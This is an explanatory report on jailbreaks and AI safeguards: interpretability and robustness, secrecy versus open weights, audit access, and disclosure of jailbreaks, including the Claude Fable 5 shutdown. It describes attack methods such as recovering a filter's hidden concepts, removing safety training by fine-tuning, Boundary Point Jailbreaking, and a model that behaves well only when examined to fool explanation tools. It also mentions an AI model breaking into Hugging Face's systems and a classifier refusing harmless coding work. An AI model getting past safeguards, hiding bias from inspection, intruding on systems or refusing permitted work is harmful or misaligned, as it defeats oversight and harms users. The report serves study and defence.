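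Making a network harder to read can make it seem safer, even to someone who has all the weights, because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker's tools no longer work well. The same caution applies to a language model whose activations become harder to interpret after safety training.

### Are interpretable models more robust?

If opacity makes models vulnerable, models that people can read should be harder to fool. One way to test this is with a *concept bottleneck model*, which first estimates properties that people have names for, then bases its answer only on those estimates. For example, a bird classifier might estimate beak shape and wing pattern before naming the species.

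Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, tested this with models that rate the emotions in film music. Their interpretable model first estimated seven musical properties, such as dissonance and melodiousness, then calculated eight emotion ratings from them. The researchers attacked it and two ordinary models with tiny changes to the input. The interpretable model's errors grew much less than theirs, and about as little as those of models with adversarial training.

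One of the ordinary models had the same structure as the interpretable one, including the narrow layer of seven values, but nobody had trained that layer to represent musical properties, so the structure alone doesn't explain the difference. But the interpretable model had also learned from a second collection of 5,000 labelled clips, while the ordinary models had only the main collection of 360, so some of its robustness may have come from the extra data. It was also slightly less accurate on unaltered music, with an average correlation of 0.67 with listeners' ratings, compared with 0.70 and 0.73 for the ordinary models. Hoedt and colleagues tested only one interpretable model on one task.

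A readable layer can also give an attacker something to aim at. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, studied a concept bottleneck model that identifies 15 bird species from 312 visible properties. The last step is linear, so the smallest change to the properties that makes the true species $y$ lose to another species $t$ has a simple formula:

$$\delta = \frac{\beta}{\|w_t - w_y\|^2}\,(w_t - w_y)$$

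Here $w_t$ and $w_y$ are the weights for the two species, and $\beta$ is the true species' lead. The formula gives which properties to change and by how much, but the attacker still has to find a change to the photograph that produces those values.

Sridhar's experiments compare versions of the concept model only with one another, so they do not show that interpretable models are easier to attack than opaque ones. Many ordinary classifiers also end in a linear step, and an attacker with the weights could apply the same formula there without knowing what the values meant.

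The proposed defence is also less impressive than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, training increased the change needed for an attack from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the original. In the results table, the setting that reaches 4,200 has an accuracy of 61.6%, down from 72.2%. At the setting that Sridhar recommends, accuracy is 70.2% but the required change is only 14.3.

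### Explanations that hide the reason

Many explanation tools don't look inside a model at all. LIME and SHAP, two widely used ones, make altered copies of an input, record how the model's output changes, and estimate how much each part of the input mattered. The company that built a model can exploit this to hide a bias. The altered copies often look unlike real data, so the company can build a classifier that recognises them and behaves well only when it is being examined:

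$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the biased model and $\psi$ a harmless one. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated an earlier experiment with a model that used race to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Once they added the switch, both tools tended to attribute the predictions to irrelevant information instead of race. The deception worked better the more accurately the classifier recognised altered copies.

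Multiplying the scores from LIME and SHAP gave explanations that were harder to manipulate. But Chauhan and colleagues used classifiers designed to fool each tool separately, and did not build one to fool the combination. Their result is therefore open to the same objection as the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

Explanations can still help an honest developer. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, used LIME during training to find parts of a picture that influenced the classifier without being relevant or stable. They masked those parts, trained the classifier to be less sensitive to them, and repeated the process. They report substantial gains in robustness on small photographs. Their method also includes adversarial training, which could account for some of the gain. They assessed relevance partly by comparison with another neural network, which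 may itself be inaccurate.

### Finding faults and fixing them

People who attacked Anthropic's classifiers from outside found both weaknesses that led to the new version. The repair required no knowledge of the protected model's activations. Once the developers had seen answers written in code words, they could work out that the classifier needed to process the request as well as the answer.

Some flaws are in the software around a model. During the test of the prototype, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to the software around the classifier, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Even a complete understanding of Claude's activations would not have revealed this flaw.

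White-box access has helped more with diagnosis. Qi and colleagues used it to develop a better training method, and others used it to weaken the attention that GCG suffixes capture or, more crudely, to remove a whole circuit. In all three cases, researchers worked out what to change by looking at the model's internals, which they might not have managed from a list of successful jailbreaks.

A probe uses a model's activations, but it can work well even if nobody knows what its weights represent. Developers train it on examples labelled harmful or harmless, as they would a separate classifier. When it misses an attack, they can add that attack to the examples and train it again, so they are still patching flaws by trial and error, though with better information.

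To block all jailbreaks systematically, as Amodei hopes to do, developers would need tools that can predict a flaw before anyone exploits it. Chen and Lindsey's discovery about spaced-out spelling came close to such a prediction, but that flaw only made Claude refuse too much. Developers still have to attack a repaired model again to find out whether the repair worked.

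## Does secrecy about models protect users or hide flaws?

Researchers can look inside a model only if they have its weights, which the developers of the leading models keep private. These developers also withhold most details of their filters and training data, and often the reasoning a model writes before it replies. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that the industry is divided over whether open or closed models are safer.

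Whether secrecy protects users depends largely on what the developer withholds. Keeping weights private gives some protection, but in the best-documented case, hiding the list of what a filter blocks seems to have protected hardly anyone.

### Should a model stay safe when attackers know its design?

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak, and a key is much easier to replace than a design. Computer scientists call reliance on a hidden design "security through obscurity", usually as a criticism.

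The principle is hard to apply to AI because a model has no equivalent of the key. If its weights leak, the developer can't cheaply replace them. AI defences are also much weaker than good ciphers, which have survived decades of public attack. Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve of the published defences they tested. So a developer that published everything today would be publishing a system that experts know how to break.

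Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that attackers know how a system works, but they don't have to publish the details. A developer can test a model against attackers who know everything about it and still keep the weights private to slow real attackers down. It is harder to determine whether secrecy hinders attackers more than it hinders the people trying to find and fix flaws.

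### The Stable Diffusion filter

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The code for its safety filter was public, but the list of what it blocked was not. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used the code to work out how the filter operated.

The filter passes each finished picture $x$ through CLIP, an encoder from OpenAI that gives pictures and matching captions similar lists of numbers. It compares the result, $E(x)$, with the encodings $c_1, \dots, c_{17}$ of 17 forbidden concepts and blacks out the picture if, for any of them,

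$$\cos\big(E(x),\, c_i\big) > t_i$$

where $t_i$ is that concept's threshold. If the picture resembles one of three further concepts, the thresholds fall and the filter becomes stricter. The developers had published the encodings but not the words behind them.

Recovering a word from the numbers that encode it is hard, but anyone can encode a guess and see whether it matches. The researchers tried long lists of likely words, the same method attackers use to recover weak passwords from the disguised form a website stores. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came very close on the other two.

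The filter's 17 concepts were all sexual, so it didn't block violence or gore. The three extra concepts described children, but they only made the filter stricter about sexual content, so it didn't block violent pictures of children either. It also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers asked for Joe Biden or an unnamed man or woman instead.

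The secrecy probably hurt honest developers more than attackers. A company building an app on Stable Diffusion could easily have assumed that the filter blocked gore and not added its own. Attackers didn't need the list, because the researchers found a general way to get sexual pictures past the filter without it. Anyone running the model on their own computer could also remove the filter. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) cites an August 2022 tutorial on how to do this "in 5 seconds".

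The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had disguised the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers call this a valid point but think the drawbacks outweigh it. Early testers had little chance to catch the problem because the developers added the filter only three days before the public release.

This example involves one old filter that was only partly secret. The researchers could guess the words because they had the encodings. They could not have used the same method on DALL·E 2, because OpenAI had described that model's filter only in general terms. The case is therefore good evidence against disguising part of a public system, but weaker evidence against keeping a whole system private.

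### What auditors miss with only inputs and outputs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need much more than the ability to send prompts. The table shows which tests each kind of access makes possible.

| What the auditor has | Tests it allows |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Test questions, handwritten attacks, attacks built on other models, searches without gradients |
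| Probabilities of possible outputs | Searches guided by those probabilities |
| Gradients | Searches such as GCG, run on the model itself |
| Weights and activations | Attacks on the activations, interpretability |
| Permission to retrain the model | Checks for abilities that safety training suppressed |
| Code, training data and internal test results | Review of the developer's methods, and tests that fill gaps in the developer's own |

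Auditors with the weights can attack a model's activations directly, without having to find words that produce the same effect. Suppose $h$ stands for a model's early layers and $g$ for the rest. For an ordinary prompt $x$, the auditor looks for the most damaging change to the activations:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; R\big(g(h(x)+\delta)\big)$$

where $R$ scores how harmful the output is. Gradients work better here than on text, as they do with pictures. If no change up to size $\epsilon$ produces a harmful output, then no prompt whose activations lie within that distance of $h(x)$ will produce one either, including prompts that nobody has thought of. That is a stronger assurance than any number of refusals can give. In practice the search may miss a damaging change, or find one that no real prompt could cause.

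Casper and colleagues also point out that black-box auditors can't study a model separately from its filters, so they may not know which of the two caused a refusal. A developer who knows the test questions in advance can train the model to answer those properly without fixing the underlying flaw.

Companies haven't always welcomed deeper audits. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

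Their own case rests on earlier research. They did not run the same audit with and without deeper access, and they acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more modestly that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit, because the results show how the system behaves, whatever is inside it. Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need deeper access.

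### What attackers gain from openness

The clearest danger of publishing weights is that users can remove the safeguards, after which they no longer need a jailbreak. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Deleting the refusal direction also takes little compute.

Developers also lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. When someone finds a flaw in a closed model, the company can fix it for every customer at once and ban people who exploit it, but existing copies of an open model stay unchanged unless their owners update them.

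Open weights can also help people attack closed models, as when GCG suffixes computed on open models worked on commercial chatbots. A guest on CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks found on small open models that worked on leading systems. That is one person's account, and controlled experiments have found that attacks transfer unreliably between models, especially when they use images.

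A company can't prevent transfer by keeping its weights private, because attackers can develop their attacks on another company's model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones, so attackers will have capable models to work with whatever one company does. A company probably takes a bigger risk if it publishes a model very similar to its closed product, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that attack images did transfer between near-copies of a model.

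When a filter is published, attackers can practise against it on their own computers, where nobody can monitor them. If they had to send thousands of test prompts through a customer account instead, the company might notice. Small details about a filter can also help attackers. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that government testers used its classifiers' scores to refine their attacks. Criminals could presumably do the same, which is a good reason not to show customers the scores.

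Seeing GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning helped OpenAI's own testers find jailbreaks. Publishing a model's hidden reasoning would help outsiders judge how close the model came to complying with a harmful request, but it would give attackers the same information. It might also mislead people, since Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning.

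Closed models can also hinder defenders. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* describes how an experimental OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack, but hosted models blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers. The article also quotes a July 2026 letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other companies said that openness may be among the most important paths to AI security. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, so it has a financial interest in openness. But outsiders could not have done most of the research on refusal directions and attention heads without open weights.

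### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best measure of how much companies disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria, with one point for each kind of information a company made public. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024.

The fall is hard to interpret, because 55 of the criteria were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made some criteria stricter. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14, so the team had to search for public information on the other six. Still, some companies had stopped publishing things they used to disclose.

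Information about safety tests was particularly scarce. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and reported the results at release. All of these except AI21 Labs disclosed how well their safeguards worked. None published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those safeguard tests.

Releasing a model's weights did not guarantee transparency about its risks. The table shows the percentage of criteria that nine of the companies met in three areas.

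| Company | Weights of main model | Model design | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 75 | 20 | 20 |
| Meta | Open | 75 | 20 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Open | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 25 | 60 | 80 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Google | Closed | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| xAI | Closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone could have tested Alibaba's model thoroughly, but without the company's own findings to start from. OpenAI published far more about its safeguards but kept the model itself private. The index has only four or five criteria in each area, so small differences in score mean little, and the scores describe models from 2025. It also measures whether a company reports its tests, so a high score doesn't mean that the model is hard to attack.

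Companies disclose even less about training data. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage them, a reason unrelated to stopping attacks. The secrecy can still conceal safety problems. The Stack reported that the US Government Accountability Office, in its review of generative AI, could not judge whether developers' methods for screening training data worked because the developers had not shared them. Open weights do not solve this. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) adds that developers rarely share their training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to examine how a model was made.

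### What the law requires

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires companies to publish their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Under the EU law, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out adversarial testing and document it for regulators. The California law requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to say how far outside evaluators were involved, but it lets them redact details to protect trade secrets or security.

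Companies also don't always comply with disclosure rules. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which could help outsiders investigate whether someone has tampered with it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one. Four of the five summaries they reviewed, mostly from open-source developers, were good enough to pass. Small teams had managed it, so the work involved is a weak excuse for a large company.

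The US federal government has taken a voluntary approach. In August 2026 the White House told AI companies that its new programme for reviewing models before release would not cover open-weight ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The review would therefore leave out the models whose safeguards users can most easily remove. The framework might also stay private, in which case the public may not learn how the government tests the other models.

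### Deep access for a few testers

A developer can also give trusted testers much more access than the public gets. Anthropic has done this with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It gave them models with and without safeguards, early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, documents on how the safeguards worked, and a list of known weaknesses. The testers could first develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each layer of protection.

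The testers found several universal jailbreaks and ways to mislead the classifiers with planted text. One jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. Anthropic says that deeper access let the testers find more sophisticated flaws, and that internal documents helped them decide where to look.

OpenAI gave the UK institute similar access and switched off some protections during testing so that the institute could examine others separately, which black-box auditors can't do. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and that these findings led to fixes.

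CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. Under certain conditions, an attacker could take control of a session and impersonate the user. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were unusable, but CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

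These are the best examples of deep access leading to repairs. They don't show how much the access contributed, because the institutes also have unusually skilled staff and plenty of time. The AI Security Institute confirms in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and says that these helped its tests. It refers readers to the companies' own posts for the flaws.

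Developers could give auditors deep access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors run their analyses on the developer's computers through an interface, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors work on site. The interface would need careful design to keep auditors from working out the weights. For example, if it showed that an activation was 2 and that the activation multiplied by a weight was 0.6, the auditor could divide 0.6 by 2 to get the weight, 0.3. Repeating this enough times could reveal much of the model. Auditors could also sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

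Confidentiality protects the model, but it also limits what auditors can tell the public. Outsiders generally can't repeat the tests, confirm that a repair worked, or see flaws that the company chose not to describe. Sometimes even the testers can't confirm a repair, as happened to the UK institute with GPT-5.5. The arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, so a company that expected bad results could decline to take part.

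Auditors could tell the public more without revealing anything useful to attackers. Casper and colleagues recommend disclosing what access auditors had and which methods they used. A report of no serious flaws would mean much more if readers knew the testers had spent weeks with an unprotected model rather than an afternoon sending prompts to the finished product.

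## What happens when an outsider finds a flaw?

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI report flaws to developers under formal agreements. Most people who discover a jailbreak have no such agreement, and no settled rules cover whom they should tell, how to judge the flaw's severity or when they may publish it. In June 2026 a dispute over one finding took a leading model offline for nearly three weeks.

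### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. A person close to the company said the government had helped to test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

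Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon called administration officials about this on Thursday night, and at least five other companies called by the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

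That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not give specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, while the administration cited a report from a "highly credible trusted partner".

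The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### How serious was the finding?

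Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models could end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. According to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, they had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then learned that about 50 more already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of having ties to China. Some officials already wanted export controls then. A person close to Anthropic denied that Anthropic had withheld the telecommunications company's name, and said the government first threatened controls only after Amazon's report.

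A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by fixing the flaw or pausing access, instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Officials were also reacting to the earlier dispute and to Anthropic's attitude, so the severity of the controls is weak evidence of how serious the jailbreak was.

Anthropic's main defence is that weaker models could do the same. It reports that many of them, including GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, also produced the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion because its best products were off the market and it was preparing to list its shares.

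Anthropic's position had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender might ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter of support. The first signatory, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, compared the ban to a death penalty for a speeding ticket.

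Still, Anthropic's defence has two weak points. The company doesn't explain in its post how staff prompted the weaker models, and a vulnerability is much easier to find once somebody has pointed to the right code. It also describes what Amazon got from Fable 5 as routine defensive work, but in a more detailed account of its safeguards, published in July, it lists exploit development among the high-risk tasks that Fable 5 should refuse. The vulnerabilities fit the description of routine defensive work better, because Anthropic classes finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk and blocks much of that work only as a precaution.

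### Scales for rating a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published a draft scale that it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws.

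Anthropic's draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
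- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. The assessor might raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick way to fix the flaw.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today because every scanner detects the flaw.

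In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published version 1.0 of a very similar scale. Kumari's *Explained* reports that it is open for comment until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* adds that the Forum advises against relying on it before then. The scale runs from 0 to 3 on each axis. The last column of the table gives a rough score for Amazon's finding, based on the public accounts.

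| Axis | A score of 0 means | A score of 3 means | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | As capable as the model without safeguards | Disputed |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by an expert | A novice can automate an attack with little effort | 2 |
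| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 2 |

The scope score is low because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities but only on closely related tasks. The next two scores are higher because the prompts seem to have been simple, though nobody has reported a novice using them to run an automated attack, and the technique was not public. Another assessor could easily score any of the three a point higher or lower.

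The Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rating, so the two sides could agree on everything else and still reach very different ratings. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same, the gain is 0 and the finding belongs at the bottom of the scale, even with a 3 on every other axis. It would be CJS-0 under Anthropic's own draft. If instead the technique gave access to the full abilities of Mythos, as officials feared, the gain is 3 and the total is 8 out of 12.

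A score of 0 would also make the repair harder to justify, because Anthropic would have accepted more false alarms for every programmer using Fable 5 in order to block something attackers could get from Haiku.

Outsiders will find capability gain the hardest axis to score. To award a 3, an assessor has to know what the model can do without safeguards, and usually only the developer and a few trusted testers have access to that version. The baseline also moves. If a rival releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, every similar jailbreak of the better-protected model gets a lower severity score, although the public is no safer. That makes sense for deciding which flaw to fix first, but the scores would be a poor measure of overall danger.

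CNAS proposes a scale for rating jailbreaks that includes *depth*, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a conversation or a long task in which the model acts as an agent. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. If they had done this in June, the government could have checked Anthropic's main claim before deciding on controls.

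### Reporting a jailbreak

Amazon could call the White House, but few researchers have that option. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that independent researchers often have no safe way to report a jailbreak even to the company that makes the model. Both have tried to report jailbreaks themselves. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which produced the security leaderboard.

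Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI refers people to an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated response.

OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws it has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these agreements have no time limit, so participants may never be able to tell governments or the public what they found.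 The agreements also don't clearly allow participants to warn a rival company if their jailbreak works on its model.

The companies grade the submissions themselves, often by criteria that participants can't see. A company that advertises its model's resistance to attack has an incentive to give a successful jailbreak a low grade. Gleave's contacts in the industry help FAR.AI get developers to listen, but he and Barton-Cooper write that developers still dispute the severity of its findings and don't guarantee that they will act on them.

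After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic opened a more permissive channel for reporting jailbreaks that get the model to help with hacking. Anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the change to government pressure, which fits the timing. They want Anthropic to open a similar channel for weapons-related jailbreaks. The company may have a better reason for secrecy there, since software owners can at least patch a vulnerability once they know about it.

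### The case for caution

Google says disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It prefers users to report bad replies inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found they could give a reply a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form about illegal content. Neither route let them explain how the jailbreak worked, and neither came with a promise of action. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

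Evidence from Anthropic partly supports each side. Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique in under three weeks, so a narrow repair can be quick. But when government testers found a way to disguise harmful exchanges in an earlier system, Anthropic had to redesign its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks.

In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute welcomed bounties for getting past AI safeguards, but warned that sorting and managing submissions could take a lot of work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they also cautioned that a bounty programme does not automatically make a model safer. They left open how public these programmes should be.

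Developers have a less admirable reason to discourage reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone sue the developer for negligence. That may explain some of the silence, but outsiders can't tell whether a developer is avoiding such a record or just neglecting its inbox.

The best argument for confidentiality is that anyone can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it. For a weapons jailbreak, even a short delay could be dangerous, because a repair doesn't delete instructions that somebody has already saved. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this argument and would keep harmful replies and full prompts confidential, but they would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers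 straight away.

Keeping flaws entirely secret also has risks. Many people who find jailbreaks already post them on X, and Anthropic has written that if no legitimate channel pays well, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

### What software companies do

Security researchers and software companies argued for years over the same problem before settling on *coordinated disclosure*. The finder reports a flaw privately and doesn't publicize it for a limited time, typically a few months, while the company prepares a fix. During that time the finder can still warn other affected companies. The flaw then becomes public, usually with credit to the finder. The deadline puts pressure on the company, because ignoring the report won't keep the flaw secret.

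If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can help. The CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute has done this since 1988. It receives reports, arranges repairs with each company and publishes an advisory once the repairs are ready, so no single company can suppress the finding.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT process, so the finder doesn't have to work out whom to contact at each developer. The tool is at an early stage and can't make a developer respond.

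AI companies already share some information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats through a private channel, according to Meserole's (2026) testimony for the Frontier Model Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to do this more openly. It would grade each jailbreak, alert every affected developer and government at once, and pay the finder from a fund supplied by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. FAR.AI and similar groups would probably gain influence, but the figures would still be useful because the public now has no good way to tell whether reporting a jailbreak gets it fixed.

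A better reporting channel might not have prevented the Fable 5 dispute. Amazon was already Anthropic's partner and had contacts there. The company and the government lacked an independent assessment that both would trust.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to close than a software bug

A programmer can usually trace a software bug to particular lines of code, change them and check that the old attack no longer works. In complicated software, the repair may fail or break something else, but the programmer can normally explain why the flaw existed and what the change does.

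Because a jailbreak usually has no faulty line of code to correct, the developer retrains the model or a classifier on examples and hopes it learns the right general rule. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *When a Jailbreak Becomes a National-Security Event* says that retraining can take weeks, may make the model worse at other things and can never be proved complete. The underlying reason, according to CNAS, is that a model learns an approximate boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, which more examples can sharpen but not perfect.

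Anthropic's figure of over 99% applies to only one technique, so it doesn't mean the flaw has been fixed. A variation on that technique might succeed more often, and an attacker can keep retrying the original. Anthropic says that the few replies that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

Attackers are also getting better at finding the gaps. A blocked request normally doesn't show the attacker how close it came to passing. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute developed a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which starts with distorted requests, some of which pass. The attacker can't see inside the model but can use the share that passes as a score to improve. CNAS also reports that the institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long tasks within days,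 which Anthropic disclosed in its documentation for the model.

Developers can respond by blocking more requests near the boundary, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic had already made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. But defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing, so a classifier that stops criminals from looking for vulnerabilities also stops some of the people trying to repair them. A patch for a web server doesn't normally block honest users in this way.
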